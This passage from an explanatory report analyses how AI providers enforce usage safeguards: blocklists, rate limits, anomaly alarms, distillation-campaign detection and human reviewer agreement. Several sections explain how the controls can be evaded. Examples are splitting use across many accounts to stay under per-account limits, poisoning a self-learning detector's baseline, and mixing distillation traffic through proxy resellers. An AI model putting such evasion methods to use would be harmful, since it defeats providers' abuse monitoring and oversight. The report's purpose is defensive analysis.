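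Programs can also write the patterns. The SOUGHT rules for SpamAssassin came from software that looked for phrases common in spam and absent from legitimate mail. In a trial run in 2009, the genetic algorithm gave three of these rules between 2.105 and 3.270 points, so software produced both the text and the points. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents start from one phishing address and write blocking rules for the whole campaign behind it. The rules caught 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners. *PhishLumos* treats the rest as a sign of how well the scams were hidden, but some could also be harmless sites. The system produced no false positives on top-ranking websites, though this is weaker evidence about small ones. People can read program-written rules as easily as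 their own, but they should probably test them more, because there may be no author who can explain what a rule was meant to exclude.

### Removing a single entry

Defenders of lists can still argue that lists are easier to inspect and correct than trained models. Whatever produced an entry, people can read it, contest it and remove it without changing the others. Correcting a wrongly blocked website takes one deletion, but if a classifier wrongly blocks the site, engineers may have to retrain the model, and they can't be sure what else will change.

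Apache SpamAssassin's history supports this argument. In a later version of its *SpamAssassin score file*, people have replaced many of the fitted values, often with 0.1. One person commented in June 2019 that the URI_HEX test was "performing terribly". In May 2021, a developer disabled the scores of two other tests after users reported false positives, and noted that there was little or no collected mail for checking them. A company can also override any score in a local file without waiting for the developers.

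But removing one score affects the decisions that depended on it. In the set-up without network tests or the Bayes filter, URI_HEX used to add 2.8 points. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 2.7 points from every email the test matches, including spam that other tests bring to only 4.0. SpamAssassin's developers once contrasted their filter with a virus scanner, where each signature works independently and a new one can be added at any time. They needed about four weeks to rebalance the points properly after changing the tests. Simple blocklists are more like the virus scanner, so the argument for removing entries one at a time is strongest for them.

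A single blocklist entry may cover more than one decision. Google's system could replace many similar addresses with a broader pattern, partly to shorten the list and partly to catch pages in the same attack that the classifier had missed. It avoided patterns that would block popular sites, but a pattern could still block a small site's page that no person or classifier had flagged.

Reporting a mistake also works better when a page is wrongly on a list than when it is wrongly missing. The developers of *ReDence* reported all 4,042 malicious sites to Google and the other companies. A week later, Safe Browsing covered only 33.0% of them, roughly double its earlier share. By then 41.3% of the sites were offline, so some of the missing entries no longer mattered.

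When a classifier writes the list, deleting a mistaken entry may not be enough, because the next day's classifier could give it the same score and put it back. When Google finds an error, it therefore corrects the training data as well as the published list.

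## Rate limits

A person or a system has to decide what goes on a blocklist, whereas a rate limit needs only a counter and a number. The counter is as simple as any rule in a safeguard. The number looks equally simple, but the rule doesn't show where the provider got it.

### How the counter works

Many services count requests with an algorithm called the token bucket. Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Every request uses up one token. If the bucket holds less than one, the service refuses the request or makes it wait. Once the bucket is full, it gains no more tokens. (These tokens are only permits. Language-model developers also use the word for the pieces of text that a model processes.)

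A textbook chapter, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, gives the example of a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. Someone sends a packet every millisecond, three times as fast as the bucket refills. The last row continues the example by one step.

| Time (ms) | Tokens before | Decision | Tokens after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | Send | 3 |
| 1 | 3⅓ | Send | 2⅓ |
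| 2 | 2⅔ | Send | 1⅔ |
| 3 | 2 | Send | 1 |
| 4 | 1⅓ | Send | ⅓ |
| 5 | ⅔ | Refuse | ⅔ |
| 6 | 1 | Send | 0 |

Because a full bucket allows a short burst, a customer can briefly exceed the advertised rate. Suppose a service allows 60 requests a minute, using a bucket that holds ten tokens and gains one per second. A customer who starts with a full bucket can send 70 requests in the first minute, ten from the tokens she had saved and 60 from new ones. Over any period of t seconds,

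**requests accepted ≤ rt + B,**

where r is the number of tokens added per second and B is the bucket's capacity. The customer starts with at most B tokens, gains at most rt and spends one on each request, so she can't exceed the total. Anyone can check this proof without data about customers or their intentions.

Anthropic uses a token bucket for its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits for requests, input text and output text. The lowest standard limits for the Claude Fable 5 models are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. Each reply includes the customer's limit, how much of it remains and when it will be full again, so customers can see how close they are to a block more exactly than with most safeguards.

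Customers also need to know what the provider counts toward a limit. For most models, Anthropic's input limit excludes text stored from an earlier request. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a limit of two million tokens a minute lets her process ten million. In late 2026, OpenAI changed how it calculates usage for GPT-6.2. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, users could reach their allowance up to 40% faster after the change.

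### Where the number comes from

A provider can base a limit on its computing capacity, its prices, the harm that a given volume of requests could do, or the amount its customers normally use. Many limits combine several of these.

Computing capacity, rather than the risk of misuse, explains some of the largest changes in rate limits. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time. An employee estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. In May, Anthropic announced a deal for a data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips. The same day, it ended the peak-hour reduction for its programming tool, Claude Code, and doubled the tool's five-hour limits. It also raised the API limits for its Opus models. On the lowest tier, the input limit rose from 30,000 to 500,000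 tokens a minute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*.

Other limits depend on the plan a customer buys. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a plan with five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan for $100 a month. The Ultra plan costs $200 and has a weekly limit ten times Pro's, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), a Chinese news report.

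API customers could once work out which limits they would get. An older version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* said that a customer reached the second paid tier by buying $40 of credit and waiting seven days, and the fourth by buying $400 and waiting 14 days. Anthropic now assigns tiers automatically, based on "usage history and account standing", and the current page doesn't explain how it assesses either. For the Ultra plan, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that verified accounts have had no five-hour limit since the end of October 2026, while newer accounts can keep it until Anthropic verifies them. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic's system verifies accounts automatically, using information such as account and payment history. The tier and verification decisions may follow simple conditions or use a trained model's score, and customers can't tell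 from the published limits which ones they will get.

A limit based on harm is easiest to derive when each attempt has a known chance of success. For example, if a four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and the limit is five guesses a day, a thief who never repeats a guess has a 0.05% chance of finding the code on the first day and about an 18% chance within a year. The owner can accept that risk or choose a lower limit.

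Such calculations are much harder for AI models. The number of requests matters for spam and for distillation campaigns like those of 2026, which collected a model's answers to train a competitor. But one answer might be enough to help someone build a weapon, and only a limit of zero would prevent that. Anthropic comes closest to a harm-based limit with its Evaluation tier, where new organisations may start below the standard limits. It says these lower limits are part of how it "prevents fraud and abuse". They restrict new customers while Anthropic knows little about them, but Anthropic's page gives neither the numbers nor a calculation behind them.

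### Anthropic's weekly limits

A provider can also use data on customers' usage to set a limit that most of them won't reach. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, to start on 28 August alongside the existing five-hour ones. Willison (2025) quotes the company's estimate that they would apply to "less than 5% of subscribers based on current usage". Anthropic may have set the limits to affect that share of subscribers, or it may have chosen them for other reasons and then counted how many people they would affect.

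Anthropic told VentureBeat that it made the change partly because some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, which affected performance for everyone. It also told subscribers by email that running Claude around the clock was straining its capacity. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned one customer on a $200 plan who had used "tens of thousands in model usage", but it also called nonstop uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them.

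A weekly total is a reasonable way to protect capacity, but it doesn't detect sharing or resale well. Three friends who share an account and use it lightly may stay below the limit, while a programmer working alone on a large project may exceed it. Subscribers who reached the limit could buy more usage at API prices, and Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes a similar option today. Selling extra usage makes sense if the problem is cost, but it would be a strange response to someone Anthropic suspected of causing harm.

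The estimates for the most expensive plan show that the limit matched its aims only loosely. Anthropic said most of these subscribers could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, one of its models at the time. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber with typical hourly use could have run one Sonnet session day and night without reaching the limit. To reach it, she would have had to run several sessions at once or use the more powerful Opus 4, for which the estimate was 24 to 40 hours a week.

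On 13 May 2026, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) shows one extension to 19 August, but the increase lasted until mid-September. On 14 September, Anthropic replaced it with a permanent increase of 25% over the standard level. Anthropic's post, quoted in Reece (2026), acknowledged that this was 17% less than subscribers had at the time. Reece comments, "It's actually bad news." Neither announcement gives the share of subscribers who would reach the new limit. The Max plan now has a five-hour limit, a weekly limit and a separate weekly limit for the Fable model, and Anthropic reserves the right to add others.

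### Limits that an algorithm recommends

Cloudflare, whose bot scores many websites use in blocking rules, also sells a tool that calculates rate limits from traffic. In *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, Solomon and Vissers explain why a single limit for a whole website works badly. A sports fan's app might request the latest score many times a minute, but nobody needs to reset a password that often. They say the company first made an "educated guess" about how often people use each function, then set a threshold. In their example, the threshold is 150 requests a minute for score updates and would be lower for password resets.

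Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes the current version. The website's owner tells Cloudflare how to recognise a session, for example by the code that a browser or app sends after login. For each operation, such as logging in, Cloudflare counts how many requests each session makes in ten-minute periods. It uses the distribution of these counts over the previous seven days to recommend one per-session threshold for that operation, and it updates the recommendation when traffic changes.

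Owners also see the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and a confidence rating. Cloudflare advises them to use its overall recommendation instead of a percentile, because outliers could otherwise cause false positives. Cloudflare says the overall figure accounts for variation across sessions, but its documentation doesn't give the formula. When confidence is low, Cloudflare suggests that owners log the requests a limit would have blocked before they start blocking.

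The tool uses unsupervised learning, so it finds patterns in traffic without examples labelled as abuse or normal use. It can therefore learn what is usual on a website but not what is harmful. If an attacker had been active all week, the recommendation would be based partly on the attack traffic. Cloudflare offers these limits against "blatant volumetric abuse" and refers owners who want to stop abusive bots altogether to its other products.

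An owner who copies a recommended threshold into a rule has added a learned component. If she also has software fetch new recommendations and update the limit automatically, the limit can change after she has read the rule.

### When ordinary use doubles

An invented example shows the difference between a rate limit that works as stated and one that serves its purpose. A company has 1,000 customers, ten of whom misuse the service by reselling access, but it doesn't know which ten. Most customers send few requests, and a small number send very many.

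| Requests per week | Ordinary customers | Resellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 100 | 598 | 2 |
| 101–250 | 229 | 1 |
| 251–500 | 117 | 3 |
| 501–1,000 | 32 | 3 |
| Over 1,000 | 14 | 1 |

The company sets its limit at the 95th percentile, which is 500 requests a week. This affects four resellers and 46 ordinary customers. The company then releases a better programming tool, and every ordinary customer sends twice as many requests, while the resellers send the same number as before. Any ordinary customer who used to send more than 250 requests a week now exceeds the limit. The company can keep the limit at 500 or raise it to 1,000, which is close to the new 95th percentile.

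| Situation | Limit | Ordinary customers over it | Resellers over it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new tool | 500 | 46 of 990 | 4 of 10 |
| After, with the old limit | 500 | 163 of 990 | 4 of 10 |
| After, with a new limit | 1,000 | 46 of 990 | 1 of 10 |

The number of ordinary customers affected more than triples if the limit stays the same. Adjusting the limit brings the number back to 46, but three of the four resellers who used to exceed the limit no longer do. As with the retrained fraud model, the total doesn't show this change, because about 5% of customers are over the limit both before the new tool and after the adjustment.

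The counter is accurate in all of these situations. This supports an enforcement claim, that the company will apply a stated rule exactly as written. For example, "No account can send more than 500 requests a week" is true whether the 500 came from a percentile, a price list or a guess. An engineer can test it by sending 501 requests.

An adequacy claim is the claim that a rule separates harmful from harmless cases well enough. To support it, the company would have to identify the resellers, which the counter can't do. In the example, 92% of the customers over the original limit were ordinary, and most of the resellers were below it. The same limit might still be good enough to protect the company's servers, since a heavy user puts the same load on them whatever her intentions.

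### One person with many accounts

Even the claim that a rate limit is enforced applies only to the unit the provider counts. Anthropic sets its API limits per organisation, so a customer gets no extra capacity by creating more keys within her organisation, but she could get much more by registering more organisations. As *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes, N senders who each respect a limit can together send N times as much. Twenty accounts, each with a limit of 60 requests a minute and a bucket of ten, can together send 1,200 requests a minute, plus an initial burst of 200, without any of them exceeding its limit.

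In the example, a reseller with 2,000 requests a week could spread them over four accounts and stay within each account's limit of 500. Solomon and Vissers also warn that when an attack comes from many sources, each source can stay below the threshold.

To cap one person's total use, a provider must know which accounts belong to that person. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which helps where it requires verification, but the cap then relies on the identity check. Otherwise, the cap depends on how well the provider links accounts by signs such as a shared payment card or similar behaviour. One person gets several allowances if the provider misses a link, while two flatmates who pay with the same card have to share one if it wrongly links them.

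Counting by internet address instead of by account has the same problem, because a whole office may share an address. Cloudflare calculates its recommended limits per session partly for this reason. Per-session limits reduce false positives when traffic grows, but someone who can open many sessions gets a fresh allowance with each one.

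## Usage alarms

A usage alarm reports a customer's account to staff or to another program, usually because the account's activity differs from a record of normal use. Unlike a rate limit, it lets the customer's requests through. The provider has to decide how large a difference is worth reporting, which depends partly on how many reports its staff have time to read.

### Four ways to define unusual use

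Let x be the number of requests an account sends in a day. Four common formulas compare x with different things.

| Method | Raise an alarm if | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cutoff | x > c | The same number is suspicious for every account |
| Distance in standard deviations | (x − μ)/σ > k | Ordinary use has a known shape, usually a bell curve |
| Moving average | x > r × m, where m is the account's recent average | The account's recent past was harmless and is a good guide to today |
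| High quantile | x > q, where a share p of past values were at or below q | Future use will be distributed like past use |

Here μ is the average across accounts, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely accounts vary around that average. People usually choose c, k, r and p, while a program calculates μ, σ, m and q from usage records. Only the fixed cutoff can work without numbers fitted to data.

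Engineers often set k at 3. If daily use followed a bell curve, 0.135% of ordinary accounts, or 1,350 in a million, would be more than three standard deviations above the average. But a few customers of an online service typically send many times more requests than the rest. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is that at most 1/(1 + k²) of accounts are above the cutoff. For k = 3 that is 10%, so the alarm could flag up to 100,000 accounts in a million.

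A quantile avoids this problem because it doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution. If p is 0.999 and use stays the same, the alarm flags about 1,000 accounts in a million, whether the million include no abusive accounts or 50,000.

None of the formulas measures harm. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that this is a central difficulty in using machine learning to detect network attacks. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the person who receives the alarm needs to know whether it is an attack. They called this difference a semantic gap. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack.

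### Misuse in the baseline

Unnoticed misuse becomes part of the baseline for the three formulas with fitted numbers, as it does for Cloudflare's recommended rate limits. If 1,000 accounts average 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off above 160. If ten of these accounts instead belong to resellers who send 1,000 requests a day each, the average rises to 109 and the standard deviation to about 92. The alarm then goes off only above 384 and would miss an account with 300 requests. With 100 resellers, the cutoff would be about 1,002, and the alarm would miss all the resellers.

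The size of this effect depends on the share of abusive accounts. If 100 accounts in a million were resellers, the cutoff would rise only from 160 to 166. Engineers can reduce the effect by using the median instead of the average, since a few extreme accounts barely change the median. The baseline is easiest to distort when it covers a small group or a single account's history.

For example, suppose a thief takes over an account that normally sends 100 requests a day and starts sending 300. The alarm goes off when a day's use is more than twice the moving average. Each night, a program calculates a new average by adding one fifth of that day's use to four fifths of the old average. The alarm goes off on the first two days. By the third day the average has risen to 172, so the cutoff is 344 and the alarm stops, although the thief is still sending 300 requests a day. Axelsson (2000), in *The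 Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warned that an attacker could teach a self-learning detector to treat his activity as normal. The provider could freeze the average after an alarm until someone has reviewed the account, but the reviews take staff time.

### A hundred abusive accounts in a million

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its alarm catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 99 abusive accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,098 alerts are correct. In general,

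**share of alerts that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),**

where b is the base rate (the share of accounts that are abusive), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Because harmless accounts outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to one, f matters far more than d. Even perfect detection would add only one correct alert.

If the staff can review 500 accounts, at most 401 of the alerts can be false. The false-alarm rate must then fall to 401/999,900, or about 0.04%.

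| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9.0% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 99 | 19.8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 90.8% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 99%, which would require a better detector. If the company only raises the threshold on its current detector, it will also miss more abuse, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of harmless and abusive accounts form two bell curves of equal width, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.04% lowers detection from 99% to about 90%. The company then misses ten abusive accounts instead of one because it can review only 500 alerts. With enough staff to review 1,100 alerts, it could accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and catch about 94 abusive accounts.

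The number of reviewers helps set the alarm's threshold. If the company hires more reviewers and lowers the threshold, the alarm may flag an account that it didn't flag the week before, even though the customer's behavior hasn't changed. An outsider who read the threshold would probably assume it reflects a judgment about what abuse looks like.

Axelsson made the base-rate argument for intrusion detection, in which software searches a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation that produces a million records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about the alarms. No experiments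 had tested how many false alarms such an officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of people who operate power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

Axelsson assumed the numbers in his example, but later measurements suggest that he was not too pessimistic. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a study of one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to real attacks. That is far worse than the one in 100 in the example above, though the share may be higher at other operations.

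Waiting for more than one alarm before acting can raise the share of correct alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes a detector useless. Suppose the company in the example reviews an account only after two alarms. If the errors were independent, about 98 abusive and 100 harmless accounts would trigger both alarms, so about half the alerts would be correct. In practice, errors are rarely independent. For example, a novelist who writes about murder will trigger a violence classifier repeatedly for the same reason.

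### Microsoft's abuse monitoring

Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI also relies on repeated signals. The table shows where learned outputs enter its four stages.

| Stage | What it uses | Learned component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content classification | Customers' prompts and the model's answers | Classifiers detect harmful content and assign severity levels |
| Pattern detection | Frequency and severity of harmful content, and signs of intent | Classifier outputs feed the score, along with "algorithms and heuristics" |
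| Review | A sample of the flagged material | AI models review it by default, and employees step in for some cases |
| Action | Findings from the earlier stages | Microsoft mentions none in the threshold itself |

Microsoft itself refers to "abuse detection models" in its transparency note for the service. Microsoft doesn't give the formula for the abuse score.

Counting how often a classifier flags a customer can also magnify the classifier's errors. If it wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 prompts a day gets about one false flag a day, while a customer who sends a million gets about 1,000. Microsoft says that a higher volume of severe content makes a high abuse score more likely, so the score has to allow for the customer's size somehow. Dividing the flags by the number of prompts would treat the two customers equally, but 50 harmful prompts sent through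 the larger customer's app would then add only 0.005 percentage points to the flag rate, which errors alone already put at about 0.1%.

A second model can correct the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Microsoft lets some customers with highly sensitive data apply for modified monitoring, in which no employee reviews their prompts. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate with modified monitoring.

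Azure customers can use a separate Microsoft feature to find abusive people among their own users. According to Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, it gives each user a score, which is a weighted combination of outputs from small machine-learning models and prompted language models. The system then flags either the users above a threshold or the "top N users". The second option can limit reports to the number that staff can read, but whether a user is flagged then depends on how other users behave. If N is 20, the system flags exactly the 20 highest-scoring users, however much or little abuse there is that week.

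This feature works only if the customer sends Microsoft a code that identifies each user. Azure's abuse monitoring evaluates the customer's Azure resource, which may serve thousands of people. Someone has to decide which activity to group together before either system can count it.

### Distillation across thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. Google has reported an increase in such attempts on its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes three campaigns against Claude to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

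That is roughly 670 exchanges per account over the entire campaigns, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could easily exceed. Usage varied widely between the companies. Moonshot produced more than 3.4 million exchanges with only "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

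Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives enough detail about three later cases to estimate daily use per account.

| Case | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 850 |

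A fixed cutoff of 500 requests a day might have caught many of Alibaba's accounts, along with many honest programmers, but it would probably have missed nearly all of Moonshot's. A cutoff low enough to catch an account with six requests a day would flag a large share of ordinary customers. Rate limits would hardly have helped, since even Alibaba's daily average is well below the 4,000 requests that Anthropic's lowest standard API tier now allows in a single minute on its Fable 5 models.

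A single request isn't enough to identify misuse either. Anthropic gives a typical example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt contains nothing harmful, but it became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Once the provider knows which accounts belong together, a simple alarm is enough. A rule that reports any group sending more than 100,000 requests in ten days would easily have caught the Moonshot case.

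### Linking the accounts

A provider can find some links between accounts with a simple lookup, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic found among DeepSeek's accounts. If an operator avoids such overlaps, the provider has to compare behaviour instead. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise distillation, as well as tools that detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. To identify the companies behind the campaigns, it used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity.

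The base-rate problem is worse for links than for accounts, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a linking program wrongly connected one in a billion unrelated pairs, it would still create about 500 false links. If the program also groups accounts A, B and C together whenever it links A to B and B to C, one false link can attach a harmless customer to thousands of fraudulent accounts. Providers can reduce this risk by requiring several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic did before it named companies. Anthropic has high confidence in those attributions but has not published an error rate for the links between individual accounts.

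Correctly linked accounts can have the same operator but different users and purposes. Distillers often buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large numbers of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also investigated an account that someone had used to write a grant application for virus research, and found that it was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

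Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. This may be because an organisation can move its traffic to another pool of accounts, as Alibaba quickly did when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000. Missing a link between accounts can also matter when only one person is involved. OpenAI banned a user who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but missed that person's second account.

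### When a false alarm is cheap

A provider can reasonably tolerate more errors from an alarm than from a block. A mistaken block interrupts a customer's work, but if a reviewer spends five minutes on a harmless account and closes the case, the account's owner may never know. At five minutes each, reviewing the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example would take about 830 hours. The provider would bear most of that burden, although some customers would also have had a stranger read their conversations.

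This reasoning holds only if a reviewer checks the alarm before it affects the customer. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require the customer to verify her identity, and she loses her account if she fails. After a false alarm, an honest customer must at least find her passport, and the identity check may wrongly reject her.

Anthropic's newer defences against distillation act on the requests themselves. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they include a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, along with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90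 to 99%.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic's false positive rate of less than 0.1%, but doesn't specify whether this is a share of requests or accounts. If it refers to accounts, up to 1,000 in a million harmless accounts could be affected. If it refers to requests, and a million harmless accounts each send 100 a day, the classifier could wrongly stop up to 100,000 requests daily. Each block might be a minor nuisance, but a customer who is also charged for the blocked request bears more of the burden than she would if the alarm only alerted staff.

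Too many alarms can also make human review superficial. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded security analysts skim alerts by severity, rely too heavily on their tools' scores, or write rules that suppress whole classes of alert. An analyst who mostly follows the severity score adds little to the model's output. A suppression rule may be easy to read, but it creates a blind spot that an attacker can use.

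Reviewing more alerts can also cause a system to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which analysts correctly confirm 90% of real attacks. When they can review only 12% of alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, it acts on only 0.7% of harmless events, but it also acts on only 88.5% of attacks because the analysts dismiss some real ones. These figures come from a model, not from observing analysts, and the system would miss fewer attacks if the analysts were more accurate.

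Even if false alarms do little harm, an alarm is no help against abuse it misses. A provider may still learn of the abuse in other ways, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the places its investigators get leads. Anthropic reports that it also used an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse to update its classifiers. Such updates should help most against abuse that resembles what the company has already found.

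A correct alarm can also come too late. A reviewer who confirms a distillation campaign can ban the accounts but can't take back the answers a competitor has already collected. For this kind of misuse, a provider has good reason to let a classifier block requests before anyone has reviewed them, even though its mistakes then affect customers directly.

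## Human reviewers

An escalation path is the sequence of steps by which a flagged case reaches the people who decide what to do about it. A provider can specify those steps as precisely as any rule, but it is much harder to specify what those people will decide.

### What reviewers do

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes several kinds of human review. When a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI takes the image down and a moderator reviews it. If the moderator judges it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC. If the image doesn't meet the legal definition, OpenAI considers whether it breaks the company's own policies. Staff also hear appeals from banned users, and investigators look for new forms of abuse.

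Reviewers also supply the input to a rule that looks fully automatic. OpenAI's software records each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated violations. The individual violations that can lead to a ban typically come from manual review.

Customers can also act as reviewers. An AI coding agent may ask its user to approve a command before running it, which makes the user the last safeguard. In more serious cases, staff may have to decide whether to tell the police about a customer, a decision OpenAI faced over the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

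### A box marked "human review"

A decision function gives an outcome for every case, as the $500 spending limit does for every purchase. A diagram with arrows from "flag" to "human review" and from there to "ban", "warn" and "close the case" specifies only a procedure, meaning who sees the case, when they see it and what they may do. Two companies could follow the same diagram even if one banned every flagged customer and the other banned none.

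OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated systems flag content and staff "may review" it to decide on an action. OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It may give the user reasons, and it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI doesn't state how it weighs these factors, so readers can't tell whether one serious violation outweighs five minor ones.

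Engineers can't repeat a reviewer's decision under the same conditions, as they can with a frozen classifier, because the reviewer may remember the case, feel more tired or have read new guidance since. The closest substitute is to give the same cases to several reviewers and measure how often they agree.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is the share of cases on which they reach the same decision, but it can mislead when most cases are harmless. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 flagged accounts. Each refers ten to a senior team, and five of these are the same accounts. The reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 accounts, but they both referred only five of the 15 that at least one of them referred.

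| | B refers | B closes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A closes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 accounts, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked ten accounts at random, they would both have referred an account 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both closed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). They would have agreed on 82% of accounts without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

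**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table is more informative than either number for a customer whose account was referred by reviewer A, because it shows that reviewer B would have closed half of the cases A referred.

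Kappa also depends on how common each decision is. If each reviewer referred 50 accounts and 45 of those were the same, they would again agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models, warns against directly comparing kappas for decisions with different numbers of options and different distributions. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake, so a high kappa doesn't mean they are right.

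### Agreement on harmful content

Trained people can agree well on whether a request is harmful. For *SalamahBench*, two annotators judged a sample of 500 prompts and agreed on 91.0% to 94.4% of them, depending on the question, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.89.

Choosing an action is closer to what a provider's reviewers do. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases. They agreed on 85.5%, but in most of those cases both chose to allow. In the 12,475 cases where at least one chose another action, they disagreed about a third of the time. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were over the fine distinction between a warning and a review. In the rest, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse the request outright.

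Agreement falls further on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) took prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged and compared several people's ratings of 225 of them. Kappa was 0.55 when the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful. On the original four-point scale, people who disagreed were typically one step apart. This sample probably resembles a reviewer's workload more closely than a random sample would, because providers send people the cases that their software can't settle.

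Longer material is also harder to judge. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors, raters agreed less about whole conversations than about single exchanges, by about 0.05 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, probably because they had to decide when a conversation became harmful. A reviewer who reads weeks of an account's history has the same problem on a larger scale. Crowd workers also agreed with each other less than specialists did, though the crowd workers answered a more subjective question.

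The same group of raters can agree well about one AI model and less well about another. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), seventeen people rated how harmful four models' answers were. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which hardly matters for safety. Still, a company that measures its reviewers' agreement on one model can't assume the figure will hold for the next.

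### Noise audits

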